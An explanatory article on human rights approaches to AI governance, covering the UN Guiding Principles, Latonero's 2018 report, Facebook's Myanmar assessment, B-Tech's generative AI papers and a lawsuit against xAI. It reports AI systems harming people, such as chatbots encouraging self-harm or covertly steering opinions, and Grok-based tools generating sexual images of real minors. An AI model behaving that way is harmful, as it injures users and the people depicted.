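# Human rights frameworks for governing AI: Latonero's 2018 report and the UN B-Tech project

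## What are human rights standards, and what do they ask of companies?

Human rights frameworks for governing AI are proposals to judge AI systems, and the companies and governments that build and use them, by international human rights standards that states have already agreed on. The usual alternative is to write new ethical principles only for AI. Two prominent examples of the human rights approach are a 2018 report by the researcher Mark Latonero and B-Tech, a project of the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR). Both rely on a body of law that began after the Second World War with governments in mind, and on a later attempt to work out what that law means for businesses.

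### The Universal Declaration and the two covenants

The founding text is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 10 December 1948 by 48 votes to none, with 8 abstentions. Its rights include life, privacy, education, free expression, peaceful assembly and freedom from discrimination.

Some drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights wanted a declaration first and treaties later, while others wanted binding obligations from the start. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the UN commission in charge decided to finish a non-binding declaration as quickly as possible and keep working on the treaty, which was harder and more controversial. The treaty work took until 1966, and by then the ideological divisions of the Cold War had split it into two treaties. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers matters such as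 expression and fair trial, and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers matters such as health and housing. Both bind the states that ratify them. Lawyers call the Declaration and the two covenants together the International Bill of Human Rights.

The Declaration has had more influence than its legal form would suggest. Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade, in *Universal Declaration of Human Rights*, an introduction for the UN's legal library, credits it with inspiring more than seventy later treaties and serving as a model for many national constitutions. Most states, but not all, have ratified the covenants. According to Wikipedia's article *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, 175 states were parties to that covenant in December 2025, while China had signed but not ratified it. A UN committee reviews the parties' regular reports on how they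 are carrying out the covenant. The rights a person can enforce depend mostly on national law, which varies greatly between countries.

### Why the treaties bind states and not companies

A treaty is an agreement between states. *Human Rights Impact Assessments for AI* (Latonero and Agarwal, 2021) points out that generally only states can become parties to one, which means that companies usually cannot. The United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions About the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (OHCHR, 2014) explains the duties a state takes on when it ratifies a human rights treaty. The state must *respect* rights by not interfering with them itself, *protect* people against abuse by others, and *fulfil* rights by taking positive steps so that people can enjoy them.

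The obligation to protect is the one that reaches companies, and it reaches them indirectly. A state that has promised to protect children from exploitation passes a law on the minimum working age, and a factory owner then answers to that law in a national court. The treaty itself stays between states. (There are exceptions in other fields. The law of armed conflict, for instance, places some obligations directly on private actors.)

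This arrangement depends on states being able and willing to regulate, and many are not, particularly when the company is a large multinational and the harm happens far from its headquarters.

### How Ruggie's framework became the UN Guiding Principles

In 2005 the UN Commission on Human Rights asked the Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, to appoint someone to clarify the human rights duties of states and businesses. He chose John Ruggie, a professor at Harvard. Three years later, in *Protect, Respect and Remedy*, Ruggie (2008) presented a three-part framework to the Human Rights Council, the body of 47 elected states that had replaced the Commission. According to the American Society of International Law's *The 2008 Ruggie Report*, he found that "governance gaps" were letting businesses harm people with relative impunity.

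Ruggie also declined to draw up a short list of rights for businesses to observe. He reasoned that businesses can affect all or nearly all rights, so any list would be both disputed and incomplete. A company can undermine even the right to a fair trial, which seems to concern only governments, by hiding evidence or pressuring witnesses.

The Council welcomed the framework and gave Ruggie three more years to make it usable. Over his whole mandate he held 47 consultations and expert meetings, and a draft he put online in 2010 drew thousands of responses from more than 100 countries. Ruggie (2011) presented the result in *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, and the Council endorsed it on 16 June 2011. The official text, the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), consists of 31 principles with commentary. They keep the structure of the 2008 framework,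 whose parts people in the field call pillars.

The first pillar is the state's duty to protect people from abuse by companies. A state may break international law if it fails to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress abuse by a company on its territory, but not merely because the abuse occurred. In the commentary, Ruggie asks states to consider a "smart mix" of national and international, mandatory and voluntary measures. He adds that a government that hires a company to deliver a public service keeps its own human rights obligations and has to oversee the contractor.

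The second pillar is the company's responsibility to respect human rights, which means not infringing them and dealing with the harms it is involved in. OHCHR uses "responsibility" instead of "duty" to indicate that international law generally does not impose this obligation on companies directly. The responsibility still applies to every company, whatever its size, and covers at least the International Bill of Human Rights and the core labour standards of the International Labour Organization. It applies even where national law is weaker or not enforced. A company cannot make up for a harm in one place by doing good in another.

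The third pillar is access to remedy, which means whatever puts a harm right for the person who suffered it, such as an apology, compensation, restitution or a guarantee that the practice will stop. States must make sure that people can seek remedy through courts and other bodies such as ombudsmen. Companies should run or join complaint channels that people know about and trust, but they may not use these channels to stop anyone from going to court.

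### Human rights due diligence, step by step

Most of what the UN Guiding Principles call for companies to do in practice falls under human rights due diligence. This covers risks to other people, unlike the checks a firm makes to protect itself. A company first makes a public policy commitment, approved at its most senior level, and then carries out due diligence as an ongoing cycle.

A company first assesses its impacts on human rights, both the harms that have already happened and those that might. For a clothing brand, the people who may be affected include its own staff, workers in its suppliers' factories and families who live near those factories. The brand should consult them directly where it can. A firm with thousands of suppliers cannot examine each one, so it should start where the danger is greatest, for example with materials from a region known for child labour.

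One tool for this step is the human rights impact assessment, a study of how a particular project, product or policy affects specific rights. Latonero and Agarwal note that the UN Guiding Principles prescribe no exact method for it. A single assessment does not amount to due diligence, according to OHCHR's interpretive guide, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012). Unless a company's business and surroundings hardly change, it needs to assess again before a product launch, before entering a new market, when social tensions rise, and periodically in between.

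Next the company acts on what it has found, and how well it can do so depends largely on who controls the budget. In a big firm, the people who study human rights usually work separately from the people whose decisions cause the harm, such as the buyers who set prices and delivery dates. The firm therefore has to make someone with real authority responsible for fixing each problem.

The company then tracks whether the fix worked, using both numbers and the views of those affected. The United Nations guide warns that a fall in complaints may mean that conditions have improved, but it may also mean that workers have stopped trusting the complaints system or that somebody is intimidating them.

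The company also reports on what it has done. If the risks are severe, it should report formally and publicly, with enough information for outsiders to judge whether its response was adequate, but without endangering the people concerned.

Remedy goes alongside this cycle and addresses harm that has already occurred, while due diligence is mainly about harm that a company can still prevent or reduce. Remedy also helps with due diligence, because a working complaints channel is often how a company first learns that something has gone wrong.

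### Cause, contribute, directly linked

How much a company has to do depends on how it is involved in a harm. Ruggie distinguished three kinds of involvement, and the examples below follow those in the United Nations guide.

| Involvement | Example | What the company should do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A manufacturer exposes its own factory workers to hazardous conditions without proper safety equipment. | Stop the harm, or prevent it. | Provide it, or cooperate in providing it. |
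| Contribute | A retailer changes an order at the last minute but keeps the deadline and the price, which pushes its supplier to breach labour standards. | Stop its own contribution, and use its leverage to reduce whatever harm remains. | Provide it, or cooperate in providing it. |
| Directly linked | A supplier breaks its contract and passes a retailer's embroidery to children working at home. | Use its leverage over the supplier to prevent or reduce the harm. | No obligation, though it may choose to help. |

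Leverage is the ability to change the behaviour of whoever is doing the harm. A retailer that buys most of a factory's output has a lot of leverage, while a small customer has little. A company without leverage should try to gain some, for instance by working with other buyers. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing whether leaving would hurt the same people further. If it stays because it has no other source for something essential, it should be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm, and it has to accept the reputational, financial and legal consequences. The more severe the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see change.

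Under this scheme, whether a company has any responsibility for an abuse depends on its connection to the abuse, not its influence. A firm with little influence still has to act if its product is linked to an abuse.

The boundary between contributing to a harm and being directly linked to it matters most, because the obligation to provide remedy applies to the first but not the second. OHCHR's own examples show that the boundary is not sharp. In its 2014 FAQ, OHCHR treats financing a construction project that will entail forced evictions as contributing. In its 2012 guide, it treats a loan to a business whose activities lead to evictions, in breach of agreed standards, as direct linkage. The lender does much the same thing in both cases. The difference seems to be whether the evictions were part of the plan or a departure from it, and so what the lender could have foreseen. A company facing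 a claim has an obvious reason to argue that it was only directly linked to the harm.

### Which harms come first

When a company cannot address every harm at once, it should begin with the most severe. It judges severity by how grave the harm is (its scale), how many people it affects (its scope), and whether anyone can restore those people to their previous position. A harm can count as severe on any one of these criteria.

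Suppose a clothing company finds that one supplier's factory pays 2,000 workers their overtime a month late, and another's, with 200 workers, keeps its fire exits locked. The company should address the locked exits first, because workers could die in a fire, whereas the late wages can be made up. This is true even though the late pay affects more people and is already happening, while a fire may never happen.

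This differs from ordinary risk management, in which a manager multiplies an event's severity by its likelihood. Likelihood can still help set the order in some cases, but under the United Nations guide a low probability alone does not justify delaying work on a severe harm. The guide also rules out weighing the cost of prevention against what the company would lose if it were held to account. Ranking only sets the order of work, so the company still has to deal with the late wages after the doors are unlocked.

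### What kind of rule this is

The UN Guiding Principles are not a treaty, so states cannot ratify them. They create no new legal obligations, no court enforces them as such, and they have no complaints body of their own. Someone with a grievance against a multinational can go to a National Contact Point, an office that states set up under the separate guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, but its role is to mediate. *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2023), a resolution that the UN Human Rights Council adopted without a vote, uses similarly non-binding language, "encouraging" technology companies to implement the Principles.

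In its FAQ, OHCHR argues that the UN Guiding Principles are not merely voluntary, even though they are not legally binding in themselves. It says that states' duty to protect human rights rests on treaties that do bind them, and that companies face national laws, contract terms and public opinion that reflect the same expectations. This is right about states. Companies, however, are legally bound to meet these expectations only where a law or contract includes them, and elsewhere they risk only their reputation.

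National and regional lawmakers can supply that force. The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, for example, requires very large companies to carry out human rights due diligence across their chain of activities. But standards can lose much of their scope when they become law. The EU cut the directive back in February 2026, and its due diligence requirements now apply to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, according to the National Law Review's *Corporate Reporting and Due Diligence Entering a New Era in the EU* (2026). Member states have until 26 July 2028 to write the changes into national law, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal* (2026). The UN Guiding Principles have no such size threshold, and OHCHR's example of a high-risk business is a minerals trader with fewer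 than ten staff.

Data & Society, a research institute, published Latonero's report on AI and human rights in October 2018. OHCHR announced B-Tech in August 2019 in *OHCHR launches call for input on Business & Human Rights in Technology*. The project was meant to give authoritative guidance on applying the UN Guiding Principles to technology. Both the report and B-Tech draw on international human rights standards.

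## What did Latonero's 2018 report argue, and how did its main proposal fare?

In early 2018, most people debating the social effects of AI focused on ethics, and few brought up human rights. Mark Latonero was then a senior researcher at Data & Society. According to his staff profile there, *Mark Latonero*, he had also run a research programme on technology and human trafficking at the University of Southern California and consulted for OHCHR. On 26 and 27 April 2018, he held a workshop at Data & Society on AI and human rights for people from technology companies, civil society, universities, governments and international organisations. His report followed in October.

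### Why rights and not ethics principles

Less than three weeks after the workshop, Van Veen and Cath (2018) took up its central question, what human rights add to AI ethics, in a blog post titled *Artificial Intelligence*. Their main example was Microsoft, which had promised that principles such as fairness, inclusiveness and transparency would guide its work on AI, and had proposed an internal committee of senior staff to monitor them. Van Veen and Cath asked who would decide that Microsoft had been unfair, and who it would then answer to. They argued that in human rights law, courts and other bodies have spent decades working out what counts as a violation and what the remedy should be.

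Governments were not doing much better. Van Veen and Cath cite a 2017 study in which researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found no reference to the human rights framework in AI strategies from the White House, the European Parliament or the UK House of Commons.

The argument that Latonero (2018), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, went on to make can be set out in five steps:

1. Some AI systems already violate fundamental rights, and the people trying to guide AI have no agreed standard to steer by.
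2. If AI is to benefit the common good, the people who design and deploy it must at least avoid harming fundamental human values.
3. International human rights express those values in a form that is robust and global.
4. Human rights also carry moral and legal weight, protect everyone regardless of country, and come with institutions that can investigate and redress harm.
5. Developers and governments should therefore use human rights as a "North Star" for AI.

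The point about institutions in step 4 owes most to van Veen and Cath. Step 2 is modest because it sets only a minimum. An AI system could respect everyone's rights and still be wasteful or useless. In his executive summary, reproduced in the blog post *AI and Human Rights* (2018), Latonero claims only that human rights help with "an important class of risks and harms" and concedes that they cannot address every concern about AI. Steps 3 and 4 are more ambitious, and critics have mostly focused on them.

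Anna Su, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, later gave these two steps more support in *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance* (2022). She reports that companies, governments and others had issued 167 statements on AI ethics and governance by April 2020. Many promise fairness, a word for which the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has counted at least 21 definitions. Human rights courts and campaigners have argued over terms like equality and discrimination for decades, which Su thinks has narrowed their plausible meanings. She also points out that most of the statements came from Europe and North America. Human rights institutions give people elsewhere a way to be heard, and a shared standard would make it harder for companies to move to whichever country has the weakest rules.

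### AI controversies as rights questions

Latonero applied the argument to non-discrimination, equality, political participation, privacy and freedom of expression, connecting recent controversies over AI to each right. He also gave a more hopeful example, in which designers who anticipate harm to disabled people can build systems that protect and promote their rights.

Latonero and Agarwal discuss a study that shows what a human rights analysis can add. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The systems were less accurate for women than for men and for darker skin than for lighter skin, and errors were much more frequent for darker-skinned women. An engineer can measure this gap but cannot tell from the numbers whether it is acceptable. Human rights law offers a way to decide when a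 statistical difference amounts to prohibited discrimination, and so to a harm that somebody has to answer for.

Van Veen and Cath had wanted the debate to move beyond privacy and free expression to education, health and work. Latonero's five areas cover more than privacy and free expression, but none of them is a social or economic right.

### What Latonero recommended

The report has six sets of recommendations:

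- Technology companies should set up effective channels to local civil society groups and researchers, particularly where human rights concerns are high, so that they can spot risks and respond.
- Companies and researchers should carry out human rights impact assessments through the whole life cycle of an AI system. Researchers should also rethink the method for AI, and particular industries need their own toolkits.
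- Governments should write their duty to protect rights into national AI policies and any future regulation, and argue for it at the UN.
- Lawyers, policymakers, social scientists and engineers should work together to translate human rights into business models, workflows and product design.
- Academics should study how human rights law relates to ethics, to ideas of dignity and to the law of armed conflict. They should also examine trade-offs between rights and investigate what AI does to people's rights on the ground.
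- UN investigators should keep researching and publicising AI's effects on rights, and UN officials and governments should check whether the UN's existing means of monitoring and redress are adequate.

Several of these are requests for other people to supply something the argument needs. For example, if nobody yet knows whether the UN's mechanisms can handle AI, part of step 4 is still unproven.

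### Objections and replies

Latonero acknowledges that human rights were not written as technical specifications. An engineer cannot tell from the right to privacy how long to store an image of a face, or how many false matches are too many. An article from United Nations University goes further. Its author accepts that the Universal Declaration has wide support, but argues that people who prefer rights to ethics overestimate what such a general text can do and underestimate what ethics does.

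Su replies that courts have made the general text more specific. A British court, for instance, ruled that the police had violated human rights and data protection law by using facial recognition, though it did not suspend all use of the technology. The ruling is more definite than a promise to be fair, but it came after the police had used the system, and engineers have to make their choices beforehand. Su agrees that general rights still need translating into rules for each technology. Lane reached a similar view in *Clarifying Human Rights Standards Through Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, which compared international, regional and national initiatives. She found that many of them make the law clearer, but that the law still badly needs clarification, especially on the responsibilities of private businesses that develop AI.

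Rights can also conflict. Su mentions that the networking company Cisco acknowledges in its human rights statement that AI can help companies tackle hate speech and images of child exploitation but can also threaten freedom of expression. A stricter filter will usually catch more abuse but also remove more legitimate posts. Latonero leaves such trade-offs to later scholars. Supporters reply that courts settle conflicts between rights all the time, and that designers can learn from their decisions. Ethics principles conflict too (a company may promise both privacy and transparency), so this objection is no reason to prefer them to human rights.

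The objection that human rights law was built for states is harder to answer. Carnegie Council's *Human Rights Should be at the Heart of AI and Technology Governance* calls it a myth that human rights are only about governments, because governments agreed unanimously at the UN in 2011 that companies have responsibilities too. But the UN Guiding Principles they endorsed do not bind any company. Su thinks international bodies can do little to an offender except stigmatise it, although regional systems such as Europe's may do better. She gives the example of SenseNets, a Chinese company whose facial recognition products have been key to the surveillance of Uighurs in Xinjiang. Its victims have no clear legal remedy, and about all anyone can do is mobilise public opinion.

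The most familiar remedy is a lawsuit in a national court. In Arkansas, for example, a court stopped the state from using an algorithm that had cut nursing care so much that severely disabled people went for hours without food, toilets or medicine. People in countries without strong courts do not have this option. Van Veen and Cath hoped that pressure from activists and UN bodies would help fill the gap, but admitted that UN bodies had so far paid AI little sustained attention. According to *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025), global discussions of AI and human rights have still mostly led to non-binding recommendations and best practices.

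Su also raises the criticism that human rights law usually deals with individuals rather than larger structures. Someone may win a privacy case over facial recognition without affecting the surveillance economy that made the technology so common. As a counterexample, she cites Clearview AI, a US company that collected images of Canadians and marketed its facial recognition service to Canadian police. Canada's privacy regulators ruled that this amounted to mass surveillance. But they applied Canadian laws on personal information, so the case is little evidence of what international human rights law can do.

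Su's last criticism, which applies directly to impact assessments, is that companies can co-opt human rights. A company can turn them into a routine of audits and indicators, until completing the assessment matters more than what is happening to people, and then use the paperwork to fend off complaints. One of her examples is a mine in Eritrea owned by the Canadian company Nevsun. In 2015 an outside auditor called the risk of child labour there "remote". In 2020 Canada's Supreme Court allowed Eritrean workers who alleged torture to sue Nevsun in Canada. The example is weaker than it looks, because the auditor's statement was not about torture. Su's other example is Facebook in Myanmar, which Latonero had by then studied with the human rights lawyer Aaina Agarwal.

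### Facebook's assessment in Myanmar

Large technology companies took up impact assessments, though Latonero notes in his report that some had already started. Microsoft assessed its AI work, and Facebook commissioned assessments for Myanmar, Indonesia, Cambodia and Sri Lanka. Later, after a letter from concerned shareholders, Microsoft hired the law firm Foley Hoag to study how its cloud and AI products affect communities of colour when US police use them. Open MIC published a critical response titled *Microsoft's 2023 HRIA Misses the Mark on Expectations for the Tech Sector*.

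Latonero and Agarwal examine the case of Myanmar most closely. Before the country began moving away from military rule, about 1% of its people used the internet. Deregulation brought mobile access to 56% by 2015, and for many people Facebook became both the internet and the main source of news. Few independent media outlets existed to contradict what people read there.

In September 2018 a fact-finding mission set up by the Human Rights Council published its detailed findings on the persecution of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority whom the state had denied citizenship for decades. According to Latonero and Agarwal, the investigators found that the authorities had committed genocide and called for the military to be prosecuted. More than 650,000 Rohingya had fled a campaign of killing, rape and village burning. The investigators also described how officials, officers and prominent monks had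 used Facebook to spread hatred. Some posts showed photographs of dead children and falsely blamed the Rohingya. The investigators recommended that social media companies carry out in-depth impact assessments before entering any new market, particularly one with ethnic or religious tensions.

Facebook hired Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a non-profit that advises companies, to assess its presence in Myanmar. Latonero and Agarwal write that Facebook commissioned this work after the UN investigators had found genocide. The detailed UN findings are dated 17 September and Facebook published the assessment on 5 November, so BSR either worked very fast or started before those findings came out. Either way, Facebook had by then been operating in the country for years.

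BSR consulted people in Myanmar and judged Facebook's involvement by the categories in the UN Guiding Principles. Latonero and Agarwal credit Facebook for publishing the whole assessment, which few companies do, but they argue that BSR missed the two most important things.

BSR did not discuss the algorithm behind News Feed, the stream of posts that each user sees. The algorithm reportedly uses machine learning to predict which posts will hold a user's attention and get likes, comments and shares, and ranks those posts higher. This suits Facebook's advertising business but can also spread sensational falsehoods. BSR also left out the long history of state persecution of the Rohingya and did not mention them in its findings on the right to non-discrimination, although under the UN Guiding Principles, companies should put the most severe harms first.

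Latonero and Agarwal blame these omissions largely on the assessment's method and a lack of relevant expertise. Consultants had developed impact assessments for industries such as clothing and mining, where assessors can visit the factory or mine. Judging a ranking algorithm would have required computer scientists and social scientists who study such systems. Without them, BSR concentrated on Myanmar's politics and culture and on users who broke Facebook's rules. It suggested that Facebook enforce those rules, explain them better and improve digital literacy. Facebook hired more Burmese-speaking moderators and adopted a separate human rights policy for moderating content. According to Latonero and Agarwal, none of its changes involved reexamining the role of its AI systems or business model.

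BSR concluded that Facebook had neither caused nor contributed to human rights harms in Myanmar. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company in that position is not obliged to provide remedy. Ruggie took a different view of such cases in a paper on Facebook published ten days after BSR's assessment. He allowed that a company might unwittingly get a grave case wrong once or twice. But he wrote that if it persistently refuses to make substantial changes, one cannot avoid saying that it contributed.

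### Five conditions for a useful assessment

Latonero and Agarwal still think impact assessments are worth doing if they meet five conditions. These include following the UN Guiding Principles and being part of a due diligence process that covers the whole company and has senior management's support. Otherwise, the engineering, policy and marketing teams may each carry on as before.

The assessment should also begin before a company enters a country and continue after launch, because developers keep updating AI systems and the data behind them changes. Before entering, the company should record the state of human rights there so that it can later tell what its product has changed. In Myanmar, such a baseline would have shown both the persecution of the Rohingya and the laws the government used to silence critics.

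The third condition is that assessors examine the technology and the business model together with the society in which people use the technology, starting with the gravest risks to rights. They can find that the company contributed to a harm, or was directly linked to it, without knowing exactly how an algorithm works or proving that the algorithm caused the harm.

The fourth condition is a mixed team that includes technical experts and local civil society groups and draws on research into algorithmic discrimination. An algorithm may treat two ethnic groups equally overall but treat the children of one group worse, and an assessor who compares only the overall figures will miss this.

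Finally, governments should back assessments with policy and legislation. The events in Myanmar suggest that this condition matters most, because Facebook had already been warned. Between 2015 and 2017, civil society leaders from Myanmar travelled to its California headquarters several times and told staff that people were using the platform to stir up violence. They compared it to the radio broadcasts that incited killings in Rwanda. In April 2018 they repeated the warning in an open letter to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. A baseline study would have given the same managers much the same facts, and they would still have been free to ignore them.

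## What does the UN B-Tech project ask of companies that build or use generative AI?

Latonero's 2018 report called for impact assessment methods suited to AI and toolkits for particular industries. OHCHR's B-Tech project has since taken on much of this work for technology companies. It works out how the UN Guiding Principles apply to companies whose product is software, and since 2023 it has focused especially on generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request.

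### How B-Tech works

B-Tech publishes guidance, holds consultations and advises companies and governments on how to interpret the UN Guiding Principles, but it cannot inspect or penalise a company. Its other activities include public webinars for companies, a programme for Africa, and a working group of civil society organisations and technology companies, according to UN Today, a magazine for UN staff.

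B-Tech works most closely with large companies through its Community of Practice, launched in May 2021. According to OHCHR B-Tech's *B-Tech presents the Tech Company Community of Practice (CoP)* (2021), twelve companies took part that year: Apple, Cisco, Cloudflare, Ericsson, Facebook, Google, HPE, Microsoft, Salesforce, Twitter, Verizon and Vodafone. B-Tech asks each company to nominate two people, attend every core session, and send its chief executive or another senior executive to a year-end discussion with the High Commissioner. Outside experts attend as "critical friends".

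The Community of Practice sessions are confidential. OHCHR B-Tech's *B-Tech launches Community of Practice with tech company representatives* (2021) commits the project only to publishing key themes, and the group's case studies do not name the companies. OHCHR B-Tech's *B-Tech Community of Practice reflections on status of business respect* (2021) reports that a growing number of technology companies, "but not all", publish human rights policies. Readers cannot tell from this which companies lack such policies, or whether the group helped the others adopt them.

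The main objection to the group is that outsiders cannot check what it achieves. They can learn little from membership alone. Twitter took part in 2021, and five years later regulators were investigating the platform, by then renamed X and under a new owner, over sexual images made with its chatbot.

B-Tech says it keeps discussions confidential because companies need a "safe space" to talk openly about problems they have not solved. That is plausible, since few company lawyers would let staff discuss such problems in front of campaigners and reporters. But B-Tech could keep the discussions private and still publish what each member promised to change and whether it did. UN Today also mentions that companies gain goodwill and a voice in discussions about regulation by taking part. These benefits give even a company with no plans to change its products a reason to join.

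### The three papers of 2023

In November 2023, after six months of research and consultation, B-Tech published a main paper on developing and deploying generative AI responsibly, along with a taxonomy of human rights risks and an overview of what companies were already doing. The announcement, the UN B-Tech Project's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* (2023), makes three main claims.

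B-Tech first asks governments and companies to focus on internationally agreed human rights. It argues that rights direct attention to specific harms to people's dignity and equality, and give engineers, officials and campaigners a shared language. A company that follows this advice asks whom its product could hurt, and how, before asking whether the product fits a principle such as fairness.

B-Tech's second claim is that governance should cover the whole value chain, from the supply of data and expertise to the final use of the product. Harm can begin at any point. The people who label training data may work in bad conditions, a developer may train a model on biased data, and an employer may use a sound model to spy on staff. B-Tech therefore wants states to apply a smart mix of regulation, guidance, incentives and transparency requirements to all these companies, not only to developers.

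The third claim is that thorough due diligence by the companies that develop advanced foundation models provides an important basis for managing risk in the rest of the chain. The case for this is strong, because thousands of products may depend on one model, and the companies that make those products usually cannot examine its training data or retrain it. But a developer cannot foresee every use, and an app maker may be tempted to rely on the developer's checks instead of doing its own. Under the UN Guiding Principles, each company remains responsible for its own part, including companies that only buy AI. A separate 2025 report to the UN Human Rights Council covered these buyers. It warned that companies and states were adopting AI quickly and mostly without regulation, while existing ways of getting remedy struggled to keep up.

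### The taxonomy of risks

The taxonomy covers ten rights. For each one, it explains why generative AI puts the right at risk, cites the relevant articles of international law and describes real examples. The table lists each right with a main legal source and a simple example of the harm.

| Right | Main legal source | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from physical and psychological harm | Civil and political covenant, Articles 6, 7 and 9 | A chatbot encourages a user to self-harm. |
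| Equality before the law and protection against discrimination | Civil and political covenant, Article 26 | An image generator shows doctors as men and cleaners as women. |
| Owning property | Universal Declaration, Article 17 | A developer trains a model on an artist's work without permission. |
| Privacy | Civil and political covenant, Article 17 | A model reveals personal details from its training data. |
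| Freedom of thought, religion, conscience and opinion | Civil and political covenant, Articles 18 and 19 | A chatbot covertly steers a user's opinions. |
| Freedom of expression and access to information | Civil and political covenant, Article 19 | Generated falsehoods crowd out reliable news. |
| Taking part in public affairs | Civil and political covenant, Article 25 | A fake recording of a candidate misleads voters. |
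| Work and gaining a living | Economic and social covenant, Article 6 | An employer replaces illustrators with a generator. |
| Rights of the child | Convention on the Rights of the Child | An app produces sexual images of a child. |
| Culture, art and science | Economic and social covenant, Article 15 | A model handles minority languages badly. |

These rights do not all have the same legal force. Neither covenant contains a general right to own property, for example, so at the global level it rests mainly on the Universal Declaration, which is not a treaty. (The economic and social covenant does protect authors' interests in their own work.)

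The taxonomy also distinguishes between old risks that generative AI makes worse and new kinds of risk. People faked sexual photographs long before AI, but an image generator lets anyone do it in seconds and without skill. A chatbot that invents a crime and attributes it to a real person is closer to a new kind of risk, because nobody set out to defame that person. The distinction is useful because a company can hardly claim it could not have foreseen a harm that is decades old.

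The taxonomy covers only harms that people had already seen or expected soon when B-Tech wrote it in 2023. It mentions linked autonomous systems and armed conflict only briefly, and both gaps have become more serious. In July 2026, *Human Rights at the drawing board* (Research ICT Africa, 2026) described AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, as spreading worldwide. Participants at a roundtable that B-Tech co-hosted in January 2026 discussed technology companies that supply armed forces with tools for surveillance and choosing targets (Yoder and Gates, 2026).

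The taxonomy helps a company find its risks but does not give a product team practical steps to take. BSR, the non-profit that assessed Facebook in Myanmar, has tried to provide them. BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* examines how each type of company in the chain is connected to particular harms and proposes actions and remedies. Eight guides for practitioners, listed in BSR's *Human Rights Across the GenAI Value Chain* (2025), cover the fundamentals, governance, impact assessment, risk mitigation, consultation with affected people, usage policies and their enforcement, disclosure, and remedy. The guide to impact assessment is the longest because, according to BSR's *Overview of the Responsible AI Practitioner Guides*, human rights practice offers the most specific advice on that subject. Under BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation*, a company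 chooses its response according to how it is connected to the harm and how much leverage it has.

### An example: sexual images of real people

Three Tennessee teenagers have filed a class action against xAI, which develops the Grok AI models. According to their law firm, Lieff Cabraser, a man used an app on his phone to turn real photographs of them into sexually explicit images and videos. Police have since arrested him. WPLN, a public radio station in Nashville, reports that he used neither the Grok chatbot nor the social media platform X, which xAI also owns. The plaintiffs claim that the app relied on xAI's model. Fortune (2026) reported in March that, according to the complaint, the app licensed xAI's technology or "otherwise purchased its access to Grok". xAI did not respond to a request for comment.

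If this account is right, the chain has three links: a model developer, an app maker and a user.

The user caused the harm. He is not a business, so he is subject to criminal law rather than the UN Guiding Principles.

The app maker very probably contributed to the harm, even though it rented the model from someone else. Its product turned photographs of real girls into sexual images of them, and any company that offers to alter pictures of people can foresee such requests.

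xAI's position is harder to determine. It could argue that it was only directly linked to the harm, because it sold general access to a model and two other parties misused it. This would resemble the case of the supplier who broke its contract and passed a retailer's embroidery to children. But B-Tech's paper on harms by users, excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, says that a technology company can cause or contribute to a harm even when a third party does it with the company's product. The paper includes product design, promotion, selling and licensing among the activities a company has to check.

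The lawsuit makes allegations about most of these activities. It claims that xAI knew Grok could produce sexual images of children and released it anyway, and that xAI's own servers generated the images the apps' customers requested, for profit. Lieff Cabraser adds that when the public learned what Grok could do, xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers instead of switching it off, and advertised a "Spicy Mode" as a premium benefit. If a court found all this to be true, it would be hard to argue that xAI was merely linked to the harm. Direct linkage would be the better description if xAI could show that it had forbidden such uses, tested its safeguards and monitored its customers, and that the app maker had got around these measures.

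The argument would be shorter for images that people made with Grok on X, because xAI has no separate app maker to blame. It developed the model, ran the chatbot and owned the platform where the images spread.

The harm is severe on each of the three criteria. Sexual images of a child are among the gravest violations of the child's rights. The harm may also affect many people. Computer Weekly (2026) cites a study of Grok images by the research group AI Forensics, based on 50,000 posts from the last week of 2025. It found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. Some of the people may have consented or may not exist, so the figure is not a count of abuse. Nobody can fully undo the harm. According to Lieff Cabraser, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, has warned that many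 such images have already moved to the dark web. A company with a long list of risks should therefore start with this one.

Before release, xAI should have tried to make the model produce such images and consulted organisations that support victims. Regulators are examining whether X took similar steps with Grok. The European Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Probed by EU Over Grok’s Spread of Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The British regulator Ofcom is investigating whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026).

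According to the lawsuit, there is currently no way to allow explicit images of adults while completely blocking those of children. If that is correct, the developer has to block all explicit images, even though it will lose customers, because under the UN Guiding Principles a company may not accept a severe harm to protect its revenue. It should also vet the apps that buy access, watch for suspicious requests and cut off apps that break the rules. A developer has great leverage over apps when the model runs on its own servers, because it can end their access at once. If it lets anyone download the model, it gives up most of that leverage, so it has to do more before release. The app maker should refuse to undress people in uploaded photographs, and should not rely on the developer's filter alone.

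Both companies then need to check whether the safeguards work. On 14 January 2026, a statement posted on X promised "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Five months later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still on Grok. A company that tracked its results properly would find such images before journalists did. It could also publish how many requests it had blocked and apps it had cut off, without identifying victims.

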